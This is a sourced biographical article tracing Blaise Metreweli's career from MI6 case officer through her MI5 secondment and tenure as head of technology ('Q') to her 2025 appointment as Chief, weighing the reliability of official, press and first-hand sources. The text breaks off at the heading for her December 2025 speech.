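# Blaise Metreweli's career: from MI6 case officer to technology director and Chief

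## Education, entry into MI6 and work abroad

Blaise Metreweli is the eighteenth Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, and the first woman in the post. She joined the service in 1999 and became Chief on 1 October 2025. The service is commonly called MI6, a name left over from the Second World War, and its head is known as "C".

MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, mainly from people. Parliament set its limits in the Intelligence Services Act 1994. MI6's *What we do* summarises the Act as allowing the service to obtain information about the actions or intentions of people outside the UK, but only for national security, for the country's economic well-being, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. No British government had publicly confirmed that MI6 existed before 1994, about five years before Metreweli joined.

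MI6 has two sister agencies: MI5, which operates within the UK, and GCHQ, which deals with communications. MI5's *The Security Service* describes the agency's task as protecting the UK against threats to national security, which in practice means spies, terrorists and saboteurs. GCHQ (2009) described its two missions as signals intelligence (intercepting other people's messages) and "information assurance" (defending the government's own data and systems against hackers).

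### What a case officer does

Metreweli joined MI6 as a case officer, an intelligence officer who recruits agents and maintains the relationship with them. An agent is an outsider, usually a foreigner, who secretly gives the service information or help. MI6's *About us* defines agents as individuals who choose to help it collect intelligence. Abroad, case officers work from a station, the service's word for an office in a foreign country.

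Descriptions of how a recruitment begins are rare, but NGM's *What is MI6?*, a page on a law firm's website, gives one that the firm presents as a real case. Sami, a friend and former business partner of an MI5 source, now lives in East Africa and claims in an email to know people connected with the Islamic State group. MI5 passes the lead to MI6, which researches Sami with help from MI5 and GCHQ, concludes that he may be willing to cooperate, and sets up a meeting. An MI6 officer starts to build a relationship with him only after that. A law firm is not an authority on espionage, but the order of events fits MI6's description of its own work. MI6 says it looks for people with access to information the government needs, asks them to share it, protects their identities, checks what they provide and sends the result to government as written reports.

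Metreweli (2025), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, described thanking a foreign agent who had worked with MI6 for decades at extraordinary risk. In a 2022 interview with the Financial Times, quoted by Heuclin (2025) in *Britain appoints first female MI6 head, who calls herself a ‘self-confessed geek’*, she discussed how people decide whether to become agents. She said they have to make "thousands of risk-based calculations" without quite knowing how to respond emotionally, and that there is no etiquette for the situation. She thought women were especially good at finding common ground there.

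This is why MI6 is secretive about its officers. It says the secrecy protects its staff, agents and technology. The agents are the most exposed of the three. If a hostile security service learns that a visitor or diplomat worked for MI6, it can review that person's past meetings and try to find out who attended. The danger continues after the officer changes jobs, because people they met in an earlier posting may still live there.

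According to MI6's *Our Chief*, the Chief is the only member of staff whom the service publicly names. Being named does not make a Chief's earlier career public, however. Mark Phythian, an emeritus professor of politics at the University of Leicester, wrote in an article for the Finnish foundation Centrum Balticum that the public knows little about Metreweli and that this is typical of British career intelligence officers.

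### How far to trust the sources

The official biographies are the most trustworthy sources but also the least detailed. The government has no evident motive to falsify a joining date, but it has strong motives to leave things out. Its press release of 15 June 2025, *First ever female MI6 chief appointed*, ends with a biography of four bullet points. It states that Metreweli studied anthropology at Pembroke College, Cambridge, joined MI6 as a case officer in 1999, and spent most of her career in operational roles in the Middle East and Europe. It also mentions a director-level post at MI5 and the job of "Q", the head of technology at MI6. The paragraph on MI6's own website repeats much of this almost word for word, so the two amount to a single source.

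Metreweli's speech of December 2025 ranks next. It is first-hand and the government published the full text, but she gave it to win public support and attract recruits. It is good evidence of the kinds of work she has done, but it names no postings or years.

The 2006 Diplomatic Service List, the Foreign Office's published staff directory, gives a city and dates for Metreweli. Officials compiled it nearly twenty years before anyone had reason to write a profile of her. The dates deserve more confidence than the job title, because a directory of diplomats would list an intelligence officer's work under another description.

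The next sources are two past Chiefs, who spoke under their own names and know the work from the inside. Both spoke in the week or so after the announcement, when few people would have said anything unkind about a successor. Alex Younger called Metreweli an "incredibly experienced, credible, successful operational officer", in remarks to the BBC that Heuclin reports. He was well placed to judge, but he cited no specific event. John Sawers did supply a fact, which is discussed below.

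Press reports rank lowest as a class, but they vary widely in quality. The 2022 Financial Times article is much better than the rest because its reporter, Helen Warrell, interviewed Metreweli as one of three women officers and printed some of her answers. The paper quoted her under the pseudonym "Ada", and readers could connect Ada with Metreweli only after the 2025 appointment. The weakest reports repeat statements without giving a source, and some of these statements change with repetition. The Week's *Blaise Metreweli* cites the Guardian for the detail that she first applied to be a diplomat, and credits it to the biographical notes in the government's announcement. The detail does not appear in the announcement, so although it may still be true, its source is unknown.

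### Cambridge and recruitment

In February 1995, the Daily Telegraph reported that Metreweli, then 17, was captain of Westminster School in London and was studying Russian, economics, history and art. She went on to study anthropology at Cambridge, where she rowed in the women's crew that beat Oxford in 1997. She received her BA in the summer of 1998.

In the 2025 speech, Metreweli said that she had studied anthropology, "and later psychology and AI", to explore how people make sense of the world and each other, and that this drew her to MI6. That sentence is the only known source for the psychology and AI, and she did not say where or when she studied them or whether she gained a qualification. The official biographies list only anthropology. In 2022 the Financial Times described her as not being from a technical background, in a passage that Longreads' *The Secret Lives of MI6's Top Female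 Spies* (2022) reproduces. A mid-career course or private reading would be consistent with all these accounts, but it would be a mistake to describe her as a computer scientist who joined MI6.

No source explains what she did in the six months or more between her degree and her entry into MI6 in 1999. It is also unclear how she and MI6 first made contact. She reportedly applied to the diplomatic service, which is hard to square with her Financial Times interview. According to The Week, she said in it that being a spy was the only job she had ever wanted. Both may be true, since a graduate who wanted to join a service that had only just become official might well have applied first to the Foreign Office, the department to which MI6 answers. That is a guess, and the interview is the stronger source.

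In the same interview, she said her first job was in counter-proliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the parts and knowledge needed to make them. She recalled "really deep science" about nuclear technology and "incredibly close relationships" with overseas agents who were risking their lives to share secrets. Her degree was in anthropology, but counter-proliferation is one of the more technical subjects MI6 handles, and starting there may partly explain her later reputation for being at ease with technology.

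*Inside the first days of the new MI6 chief* (McElvoy, 2026) gives a different story of Metreweli's early years. As a young recruit, she reportedly organised the delivery of hampers to the homes of agents from Russia, with a note welcoming them to their new home. The hampers were meant to show the agents that the security services had spotted them, and most of them disappeared soon afterwards. The anecdote is weak evidence, since McElvoy gives neither a date nor a source. Unmasking Russian spies who have just moved in also sounds more like MI5's work than that of an MI6 case officer, though the two services do cooperate.

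### Dubai, London and a station in the Middle East

According to the 2006 Diplomatic Service List, Metreweli joined the Foreign Office in 1999, became Second Secretary (Economic) in Dubai in 2000, and had been back in London since March 2003. Dubai is her only overseas posting with both a known place and a known date.

A second secretary is a fairly junior diplomat, and one with an economic brief would normally follow business and trade in the host country. No public source establishes whether Metreweli did that work, intelligence work, or both. Intelligence services place officers abroad under diplomatic titles, a practice known as official cover. MI6 has done so since at least 1919, when it began using the post of Passport Control Officer, which carried diplomatic immunity.

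The Dubai title may not describe Metreweli's actual work there. The directory lists her as Foreign Office staff from 1999, the year she joined MI6 as a case officer according to the 2025 biography. The honours list of June 2024 also described her as a director general at the Foreign Office, when she was already a senior figure at MI6. International Intrigue's *The UK’s new top spy emerges from the shadows* called that description bland. A Foreign Office title therefore does not rule out intelligence work, but it does not show what she did in Dubai either.

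Metreweli's return to London fits the usual pattern of an MI6 career, in which, according to McElvoy, officers alternate between foreign postings and jobs at headquarters. McElvoy also writes, again without a source, of postings in the Middle East "including Iraq during the war". American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. If the directory is right, Metreweli returned to London that same month and was still based there when officials compiled the 2006 edition. She could have gone to Iraq after that, since British troops were there until 2009, or have made shorter trips that a staff directory would not record. In June 2025 the Telegraph said only that she spent much of her early career in the Middle East, during the years when British forces were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. McElvoy's phrase is the only evidence that she worked in Iraq itself.

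Sawers, a diplomat by background who ran MI6 from 2009 to 2014, told BBC Radio 4's *Profile* in June 2025 that he had not known Metreweli before he became Chief. They met on one of his early trips to the Middle East, where she was head of the MI6 station in a country he did not name. He remembered her as "impressive from the outset", clear and focused, with a quick sense of humour and a talent for managing people. Because it was an early trip, it probably took place in late 2009 or 2010, which would mean Metreweli was running a station in her early thirties, about ten years after joining MI6.

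This is the best single piece of evidence about her years abroad, because it concerns a specific post and comes from a named witness who was there and was responsible for the whole service. It also shows that by then she had moved beyond handling her own agents to directing other officers.

### Her own account of the field

In December 2025 Metreweli called herself "operational to my very core". She said she had recruited and run agents in hostile territory, led operations in war zones "to defuse threats and support peace", and tackled weapons proliferation and terrorism with partners in dozens of countries. She said this work spanned "nearly three decades", though it comes to about 26 years from her official entry date of 1999.

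In the speech, Metreweli said that she had listened to terrorists who explained how to defuse the bomb because they knew that more violence would not help, to smugglers who revealed where to find dangerous material because they wanted to protect their children's future, and to people in authoritarian states for whom talking was a release. She described types of people rather than individual cases, and no one outside the service can tell whether "the bomb" was a particular device or a figure of speech. The examples convey her idea of the job, in which the officer gets results by sitting with someone dangerous or frightened and working out what that person wants.

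The 2022 interview supports the outline. In the extract that Longreads reproduces, Ada learnt Arabic on a series of overseas postings and ran agents there, including in war zones. She took delivery of an armoured car at the start of one posting. She gave this account, or something close to it, under a pseudonym three years before the speech, when she was not yet Chief and had no need to fit her story to that role. The match between the two accounts adds some support, but both come from her.

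Little else is known about her work abroad. Nobody has publicly identified the war zones, the hostile territory or the country where Sawers met her, and there is no known agent, operation or result by which to judge her former Chiefs' praise. Her work in Europe is even less documented. The government states that she held operational roles there, but no official, colleague or reporter has described one or even given a year. She may have held them after her time at the station in the Middle East, a period with no dated posting until 2021, when she was in London on loan to MI5.

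## Countering hostile states at MI5 and running technology at MI6

Metreweli went to MI5 on secondment, which meant she worked under MI5's managers but still belonged to MI6. McElvoy writes that MI6 lent her "for a long stint from 2021". She was back at MI6 by December 2022, so the stint lasted less than two years.

At MI5, Metreweli's job was to detect foreign states secretly recruiting people in Britain. She had learnt the opposite job abroad as an MI6 case officer, trying to recruit people inside foreign states without their security services noticing.

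### Stopping foreign spies in Britain

The work starts with finding out who in the country is acting for a foreign intelligence service. Some are officers at an embassy, under the same sort of diplomatic cover that MI6 uses. Others are business people, researchers or criminals whom a foreign service has recruited or hired. MI5 investigates them with informants, surveillance and intercepted communications, then decides how to respond. It has no powers of arrest, so a prosecution needs the police. Ministers can expel a spy who has diplomatic immunity. MI5 can also warn the person or company the spy is targeting, which may end the operation without it becoming public.

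Ken McCallum, MI5's Director General, covered state threats as well as terrorism in his annual review of July 2021, which MI5 published as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*. In October 2026 he said MI5 was devoting more resources to state threats than it had in the Cold War and called Russia "aggressor number one", according to Meduza's *Britain’s domestic intelligence agency is devoting more resources to foreign threats* (2026).

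McElvoy says the cases in Metreweli's time ranged from assassination plots to attempts to steal the Covid vaccine. Britain publicly accused Russian hackers of targeting vaccine research in July 2020, before Metreweli arrived, so McElvoy may be referring to later attempts or to the department's work in general.

### The "Director K" interview

In December 2021 the Daily Telegraph published an interview with a senior MI5 officer identified only as "Director K". (K was the letter of MI5's counter-espionage branch in the Cold War.) BBC's *MI6 appoints first female chief in 116-year history* has the fullest extracts. Director K said that the threats "really are diverse" and that her staff protected government, secrets, the economy, sensitive technology, "critical knowledge" and people, by which she meant "counter-assassination". This is a wide brief for one director, because a hostile state may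 want a minister's papers, a university's research or the death of an exile, and the defences against these have little in common.

She was careful to describe the threat as "Russian state activity - not Russia itself", and said China was changing the world in ways that brought Britain both "amazing opportunities and threats". She also likened Vladimir Putin's Russia to an "unpredictable storm", according to NPR's *Britain's MI6 spy agency names first female chief* (2025). The view was not hers alone, as McCallum had drawn much the same contrast in October 2020, when he compared Russia's intelligence services to bursts of bad weather and China to a change in the climate.

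Director K also used the interview to argue that Britain's espionage laws were out of date and that Parliament needed to overhaul the Official Secrets Act to deal with "increasingly damaging activity", as RUSI's *‘More Open to Stay Secret’* (2021) noted that month. The main espionage offences dated from 1911 and relied on the idea of helping an "enemy", which is awkward to apply to a state that is also a large trading partner. Parliament replaced them with the National Security Act 2023, which made it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service in Britain. The change had been under discussion for years, and there is no evidence of how much Metreweli contributed beyond arguing for it in a newspaper.

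RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, treated the interview as one of several signs that the agencies were seeking more publicity. Richard Moore had given his first public speech as Chief of MI6 only days earlier. HSToday reported that he too had talked about Russia, saying its covert activity was becoming "more brazen". A serving MI5 director does not talk to a newspaper without permission, so the interview is better evidence of what MI5 wanted the public to hear than of Metreweli's private opinions.

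The Telegraph named Metreweli as Director K in June 2025, after the government announced her appointment as Chief. The identification is probably right, since the same newspaper did the interview. Other outlets have repeated it, including TRT World in *Who is Blaise Metreweli, the first woman to lead UK’s spy agency* (2025), which describes the post as head of hostile states counterintelligence. The UK government confirms only "a Director-level role in MI5", with no title, subject or dates. The BBC and NPR write of "roles" in the plural, but the official singular is safer.

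In a speech in December 2025, Metreweli came close to confirming that her MI5 job dealt with hostile states. She said her time there had shown her at first hand how Britain defends itself when such states target it. She has said nothing else in public about the job under her own name.

### When she became "Q"

MI6's Director General Technology and Innovation is known as "Q", after the gadget-maker in the James Bond films. No official source gives the date Metreweli started in the post, but two interviews narrow it down. She was still at MI5 when the Telegraph published its piece on 3 December 2021. She then appeared as "Ada", the head of technology, in Helen Warrell's article on three women at the top of MI6, which the Financial Times printed on 8 December 2022. Warrell had interviewed the three women over six months, so Metreweli may have been in the post by the middle of 2022, or she may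 have moved during those months.

Warrell describes the job in the article's opening, which the blog post *Sunday Long Read* (2022) reproduces. Ada is the service's head of technology, "known as 'Q'", and one of four directors-general who report to the Chief. The other two women are "Kathy", the director of operations, and "Rebecca", the Chief's deputy, who oversees strategy. Warrell agreed to leave out some details, and the women agreed to talk because they wanted more women to apply. The account therefore leans towards the attractive parts of the work. It is still the only article about the post based on an interview with Metreweli while she held it.

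These dates mean that Metreweli was "Q" for at most three years and ten months before she became Chief on 1 October 2025. She spent the two decades before that mostly on operations, according to MI6's biography of her. *Blaise Metreweli appointed as MI6’s new chief* (2025), a blog post by the consultancy Public Digital, credits her with "decades in the field orchestrating high-stakes operations and at the helm" of the technology division, which could be misread as saying that she also led the division for decades.

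The common claim that Metreweli was the first female "Q", repeated by The Week, is also doubtful. Alex Younger, then Chief, said in January 2017 that the real "Q" was a woman, as AFP's *Real-life 'Q' is a woman, British spy chief reveals* (2017) reported, but he did not name her. Another woman therefore held the job before Metreweli, unless Metreweli held it twice, which nobody has suggested.

In June 2024, while she was "Q", Metreweli became a Companion of the Order of St Michael and St George (CMG) in the King's Birthday Honours, for services to British foreign policy. The honour often goes to diplomats. Her Foreign Office title was director general, the same rank given in Warrell's article. The list does not connect the award with technology, and it may equally have been for her years abroad.

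### Why technology became a matter for the top of MI6

Younger had argued for change in a speech at the University of St Andrews in December 2018 (*MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*), three or four years before Metreweli took the job. He called his programme "fourth generation espionage", counting the world wars, the Cold War and the era of international terrorism as the first three generations. In the fourth, he said, hostile states would mix cyber attacks, false information and disguised force, and MI6 would have to combine its traditional human skills with faster innovation and new partners.

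Younger also said that the data age posed a "potentially existential challenge" to the traditional methods of a secret service. In March 2018, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had tried to kill a former colleague in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Journalists identified two of the attackers within months, partly by searching leaked Russian passport and residence records. Younger said that bulk data and modern analytics had contributed to the GRU's embarrassment, and that the same transparency would be a serious problem if an opponent used it against Britain.

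Case officers depend on meeting people unobserved, so this threatened the core of the service's work. If an officer gives a fingerprint at a country's airport under a false name and returns years later on a different passport, a computer can match the two prints. Cameras with facial recognition can record where the officer goes, and gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, may work even when the face is hidden. The country's security service can search the recordings years later. Leaving phones at home doesn't fully solve the problem, because two phones that regularly go silent at the same hours are also a clue that their owners may be meeting.

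Spies call this "ubiquitous technical surveillance". Engelsberg Ideas' *The evolving world of MI6* contrasts it with the methods of Mansfield Cumming, the first Chief, who met agents in a toupée and false moustache. The article argues that running an agent still almost always requires meeting face to face, and that airport scans and street cameras now make this much harder and sometimes nearly impossible. McElvoy heard the same worry from officers, and she expects more recruitment in the Balkans and in Asian countries near China, and less in Moscow or Beijing.

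In his speech, Younger mentioned "Q branch" as the public's name for MI6's technical and engineering officers and described cyber as the service's fastest-growing directorate. He did not discuss who should be in the senior leadership, but the speech largely explains why the head of technology was one of the four people directly below the Chief by 2022. An operation cannot begin if an officer cannot cross a border safely, so technical staff need to be involved in planning it from the start.

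### The work of "Q"

MI6's recruitment page, *Technologists*, describes Q officers as people who solve the service's most difficult technical challenges. MI6 recruits them as apprentices, as graduates or from other employers, and looks for skills in software, data, communications and computer infrastructure. Their results go to the officers who gather intelligence on terrorists and hostile states. According to the BBC, the division aims to keep agents' identities secret and to find new ways of evading adversaries' systems, such as China's biometric surveillance. No source describes a device or technique from Metreweli's years in charge, as one would expect if the techniques still work.

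Data can help the service as well as expose it. According to Engelsberg Ideas, officers once hung around cocktail parties hoping to talk to a foreign diplomat, but can now use data to understand, profile and even contact people from a distance. In her December 2025 speech, Metreweli said her job as technology director was to turn emerging technologies "from threats to opportunities", and that in this post she could "most see the world changing".

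Warrell noted that Metreweli did not come from engineering, although Heuclin reports that she called herself a "geek" in the interview and had enjoyed learning encryption techniques when young. She brought long experience of using the equipment. An officer who has met agents in a war zone knows which devices would be too slow to use or too dangerous to be caught with, which helps her decide what engineers should build. Younger praised her in 2025 for thinking about "the nexus between man and machine". He had used almost the same words in 2018 to describe where he was taking MI6, so he may have been judging her by how well she fitted his own plan.

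Staffing is the only part of the job where there is some evidence of what she wanted to change. According to the extract in Longreads, Q branch had more women than men at senior levels in 2022 but too few overall. Ada was keen to correct this, but the shortage of women in science and engineering made it difficult. McElvoy and The Week both say that she promoted neurodiverse people, a term that covers autism and dyslexia, among other conditions. Neither gives figures, and it is unclear whether the department's make-up changed.

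Pay does not help with recruitment. A cyber analyst who had worked for MI6 and GCHQ told McElvoy that the work paid less than other technology jobs but on a good day meant playing a part in "beating the country's enemies". MI6 had tried a more lighthearted approach to recruitment before Metreweli became "Q". RUSI describes a site called GeeksLikeYou, full of references to Star Wars and video games, which a TikTok user mocked, asking "Which boomer signed off on this?"

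### Outside engineers and investors

Moore said in his November 2021 speech that MI6 needed private companies to help with innovations from AI to synthetic biology. "Unlike Q in the Bond movies," he added, "we cannot do it all in-house". MI6 had previously kept its technical work to itself, but most of the relevant research now happens in companies, so it has had to find ways of working with them. This can be difficult because a company normally wants to know what its product is for, and MI6 often cannot say.

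In December 2025, Metreweli named two of the bodies that help, HMGCC and NSSIF, but did not explain either. HMGCC is His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, at Hanslope Park in Buckinghamshire. Its engineers design and build secure communications and other specialised hardware and software for national security work. It is useful when an officer needs something that isn't sold commercially, or when buying it openly would reveal who wanted it.

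The government runs the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) with the state-owned British Business Bank. The fund invests in young companies whose technology has both commercial and security uses. The companies get capital and a better idea of what the agencies need, and the agencies see the technology early. Younger said in 2018 that MI6 was using the fund to pursue "a completely different type of partnership" with companies and universities. The CIA had backed a similar fund since 1999, In-Q-Tel, whose name also borrows the Q from James Bond.

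Both bodies serve several parts of government, and neither belonged to Metreweli's department. Her speech shows that she valued them, but there is no public record of her arranging a project or investment through either. Younger has since argued for going further, calling in remarks published by The Record for a "much more forward-leaning approach to the private sector", above all in technology.

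### What MI6 said about AI before October 2025

MI6's public statements on AI in these years came from its Chiefs, because nobody else in the service could speak under their own name. In 2018 Younger called bulk data, analytics and machine learning a "golden opportunity" if used lawfully. He also said that human intelligence would become more important in an era of AI, because MI6's basic task is to understand what people in other countries intend, and this gets harder as the world grows more complicated.

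In Prague in July 2023, Moore said that his staff were combining their own skills with AI and bulk data to find and disrupt the flow of weapons to Russia. In a Financial Times article in September 2024, he and William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote that their services were using generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and pick out important information from large amounts of data. They wrote that they were also training AI to look for weaknesses in their own operations, to keep those operations secret.

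Metreweli was in charge of technology at MI6 when Moore made both statements, so her department very likely had some part in the work. But Moore did not credit her in either statement, and neither shows which projects she started, approved or inherited. The Week reports that she was said to be "very interested in artificial intelligence and its potential role in espionage", but does not identify who said so.

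## Selection and appointment as Chief

Metreweli was still head of technology at MI6 when the government chose her to succeed Richard Moore as Chief. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, a Chief "appointed by the Secretary of State" controls MI6's operations. Legally, "the Secretary of State" could mean any of several senior ministers. In practice, the Chief is appointed by and accountable to the Foreign Secretary, according to the government's page on the post, *Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS)*.

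### The Chief's legal position

The Act makes the Chief responsible for MI6's efficiency. The Chief must also make sure that MI6 collects only the information it needs for its work, and passes it on only for that work, national security, the fight against serious crime, or criminal proceedings. The Chief must also prevent MI6 from doing anything to further the interests of a British political party. That duty could become awkward, since the minister who appoints the Chief is a party politician.

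The Prime Minister has overall responsibility for intelligence, and the Foreign Secretary is responsible for MI6 day to day. The Chief reports on MI6's work to both each year and may report to either at any other time, so the Chief can take a problem to the Prime Minister without going through the Foreign Office. This may be why McElvoy writes that the Chief reports to the Prime Minister, while MI6 says that she reports directly to the Foreign Secretary.

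Some MI6 operations need the Foreign Secretary's permission. Section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* allows the minister to authorise an act abroad for which an officer would otherwise be liable under British criminal or civil law. The minister must be satisfied that the act is necessary for MI6's work and that its likely consequences are reasonable. The permission normally lapses after six months unless the minister renews it. A Foreign Secretary who appoints a Chief will rely on that person's judgement when considering these requests.

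The Act has no rules about how ministers should find candidates, what experience a Chief needs or how long one should serve. The last few Chiefs have stayed for five or six years.

### The 2025 contest

The search began in March 2025, when Cabinet Secretary Chris Wormald, Britain's most senior civil servant, wrote to government departments asking for candidates. ABC News' *MI6 has never had a woman as spy chief* reported that applicants could come from the intelligence agencies, the civil service, the diplomatic service, the armed forces or the police.

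Accounts differ on who would make the decision. Wilson wrote in the Spectator, in *Who are the contenders to be the next ‘C’?*, that an internal panel would interview the candidates and recommend one to David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, who would decide, subject to the approval of Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister. The Independent's *MI6 set to appoint first female boss* reported that Starmer would make the final decision, advised by a board that included Lammy and Jonathan Powell, the national security adviser. The Week later reported that Starmer had interviewed the last two candidates himself. If so, he probably did more than approve Lammy's choice, although Lammy held the legal power of appointment.

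No official account of the shortlist is public. In the London Standard of 18 June 2025, McElvoy described four candidates, three from the intelligence agencies and the fourth Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations. In May, The Independent repeated a Sunday Times report that three women, including Woodward, had interviewed for the job the week before. *Barbara Woodward*, an Observer profile (Anthony, 2025), reported that only two candidates were left by mid-June, both women and one of them from inside MI6. These reports are consistent with a field of four that narrowed to two, but they appear to rest on unnamed sources. The other two candidates remain unidentified.

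Woodward joined the Foreign Office in 1994 and was ambassador to China from 2015 to 2020. She had no experience as a spy. The Independent reported that her critics thought her too reluctant to challenge Beijing as ambassador, but there is no evidence of whether this counted against her.

It is hard to tell how close the contest was. In an article dated 15 June, the day the government announced Metreweli's appointment, Anthony wrote that Woodward was said to be the favourite. Journalists could write about Woodward in detail because her career was public, whereas the MI6 candidate had to remain anonymous unless she got the job. This may have made Woodward look like a stronger candidate than she was. The Times, as quoted by The Week, called Metreweli "the internal frontrunner for several years" and said that MI6 had groomed her for the post, but it did so after the result was known, so hindsight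 may have influenced its account.

McElvoy reports that the interviews covered how the running of MI6 should change. Officers had complained to McElvoy that the service was very good at gathering intelligence but sent so much of it to Whitehall that it was unclear what anyone should do about it. One insider said ministers would find a report interesting but not get a clear enough idea of what should happen next. McElvoy understood that Metreweli intended to work on this problem, but what Metreweli told the panel about it is not public.

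### An insider after two Chiefs from the Foreign Office

Two of the previous three Chiefs, Moore and John Sawers, came to the post from the Foreign Office. When the government named Sawers in June 2009, he was ambassador to the United Nations, the job Woodward held in 2025. He had also been Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser and Britain's special envoy to Iraq. UPI's *British diplomat to head MI6* (2009) reported that the choice broke with a tradition of appointing people with long careers in intelligence.

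Sawers had worked for MI6 earlier in his career, but sources disagree about when. Channel 4 News (2010) called him the first "non-spy" to become Chief in more than 40 years, but said he had been a junior MI6 officer in Yemen in the 1970s. UPI, citing a government source quoted in the Times, dated his MI6 service to the late 1990s. The earlier date is more likely, because King's College London's *Sir John Sawers* places several years at MI6 before his diplomatic career. Wilson seems to count Sawers as an insider, since he writes that the last outsider to get the job was John Rennie, a Foreign Office official, in 1968.

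Moore had a much longer history with MI6. He joined in 1987 and rose to director level, then spent more than six years outside the service as ambassador to Turkey, deputy national security adviser and political director at the Foreign Office. In the government's July 2020 announcement, *Appointment of the new Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6)*, Dominic Raab, then Foreign Secretary, said that Moore "returns to SIS with tremendous experience". Alex Younger, who was Chief between Sawers and Moore, joined MI6 in 1991 and spent 29 years there, according to his obituary (MI6, 2026).

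Metreweli's route was closest to Younger's. She was promoted to Chief directly from the level below, and her only known post outside MI6 was the secondment to MI5. An insider already knows the agents, officers and techniques, and has worked under the constraints that a newcomer would need to learn. She may, however, lack practice in working with ministers. Sawers, as Chief, sat on the National Security Council, where senior ministers discuss security policy, and on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for them. He and Moore had both spent years advising ministers before becoming Chief. Metreweli may have done so too, but no public source describes it.

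She also had less experience of speaking in public than an ambassador, who routinely gives speeches and interviews. Metreweli had spoken to the press only under other names. Hardly anyone outside MI6 had heard of her, so her appointment brought more continuity inside the service than outside it.

### The announcement of 15 June 2025

Starmer announced the appointment on Sunday 15 June 2025. The UK government press release included statements from him, Lammy, Wormald, Moore and Metreweli, and much of the wording was similar to that used when Moore was appointed in 2020. Wormald said that she would "embody the values of the Service" and be a fine role model to its staff, as his predecessor Mark Sedwill had said of Moore. Metreweli's statement, about MI6's "vital role" alongside MI5 and GCHQ, closely followed Moore's. Officials had evidently started from the 2020 text, so their changes to it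 best show what the government wanted to say about her.

Most of the new material on technology came from Moore, who had been Metreweli's boss while she was "Q". He called her "a highly accomplished intelligence officer", the phrase Younger had used for him in 2020, and "one of our foremost thinkers on technology".

Lammy described MI6 as operating at a time when "technology is power" and Britain's adversaries were working more closely together. He called Metreweli "the ideal candidate" because of her experience across the national security community, which presumably meant her time at MI5 as well as MI6.

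Starmer put the least weight on Metreweli's technical work, which he did not mention. He praised her leadership and said that Britain faced threats "on an unprecedented scale", citing spy ships in British waters and hackers trying to disrupt public services. Nobody quoted in the release said she was chosen because of her record as "Q". The government was clearly happy to advertise that record, but Lammy's emphasis on breadth suggests that it was one qualification among several.

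Lammy also said that the government was investing "an extra £600 million in our intelligence community", so Metreweli was due to take over as funding for intelligence was rising. The release does not give the period of the spending or MI6's share of it.

Younger, who had left MI6 almost five years earlier, was more definite about what she would do. "She's got a plan," he told the BBC, according to Heuclin, and he thought she knew how to carry it out. He said this was how MI6 would stay "at the cutting edge", but did not describe the plan.

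The Financial Times, as quoted by The Week, thought Metreweli's knowledge of the Middle East would be especially useful because Israel and Iran were then in open conflict. It expected relations with the CIA to be one of her main challenges, as British and American security interests were diverging under Donald Trump. Wilson had similarly written in March that close cooperation with Washington was no longer guaranteed. None of the ministers mentioned the United States in their statements.

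### The first woman in the post

MI6 was the last of Britain's three main intelligence agencies to appoint a woman as head. Stella Rimington became the first woman to lead MI5 in 1992, and Eliza Manningham-Buller led it from 2002 to 2007. Anne Keast-Butler became the first woman to run GCHQ in 2023 (Markson, *MI6 appoints first ever female chief*, 2025). The CIA appointed its first female director, Gina Haspel, in 2018. Meta Ramsay, a former senior MI6 officer, said the service was "beginning to be an odd exception" among national intelligence agencies. Wilson writes that Ramsay was rumoured to be a candidate for Chief in the early 1990s.

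In 2023 Moore wrote on X that he was working to be "the last C selected from an all-male shortlist", according to ABC News. In March 2025, shortly before the search began, he wrote that people got jobs in MI6 only on merit, but that there was "still a glass ceiling to shatter". These posts, and a press release headed "First ever female MI6 chief appointed", made it likely that people would ask whether Metreweli's sex had helped her.

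Before anyone knew the result, Wilson hoped there would be no suggestion of appointing a woman simply because she was a woman. But he thought that with two or three qualified women inside MI6, a clear break with the past "may be no bad thing". On that view, sex could reasonably count in a choice between qualified candidates. In a Daily Telegraph article of 16 June headlined "The New MI6 Chief is No Diversity Hire", Robert Mendick rejected the idea that Metreweli's sex explained her appointment. McElvoy later called the choice no great surprise, citing Moore's promotion of women, Metreweli's long operational career and her preparation at MI5.

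If both finalists were women, as Anthony reported, a preference for a woman cannot have decided between them. It could have influenced who became a finalist, but three of the four directors-general at MI6 were already women, so most of the obvious internal candidates would have been women even without such a preference.

Moore's policy may have helped to put those women there, since he told McElvoy that he wanted people to judge him partly on the diversity of the service. It could have helped Metreweli become "Q", a promotion about which almost nothing is public. It doesn't explain her earlier rise, because she was running a station in the Middle East about ten years before Moore became Chief. The evidence for her record is therefore stronger than the evidence that her sex decided the appointment, although the panel's reasons are secret and it may have considered both.

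### From the announcement to the handover

Later in June 2025, the Daily Mail reported that Metreweli's paternal grandfather, Constantine Dobrowolski, had deserted the Soviet army and become an informant for Nazi Germany in occupied Ukraine. A Foreign Office spokesperson said Metreweli "neither knew nor met" him, Dawn reported.

In its press release, the government said only that Moore would leave in the autumn. Moore wrote on X, in a post reproduced by The Express Tribune, that Metreweli would succeed him on 1 October 2025. His five-year term ended the day before, according to the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Appointment of Sir Richard Moore KCMG as the next Chair*. The announcement gave Metreweli three and a half months to prepare while Moore remained in charge.

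## Metreweli as Chief and what she has said about AI

Metreweli has given two major speeches since she became Chief, one at MI6's headquarters in London on 15 December 2025 and one at the Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar, on 5 December 2026. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, counted the Doha speech as only her second set of public remarks in the job. In London she described AI as one of several technologies changing the world and said MI6 would "excel" in it. In Doha she warned that AI could outrun human control and asked companies and governments to act.

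### The speech of December 2025

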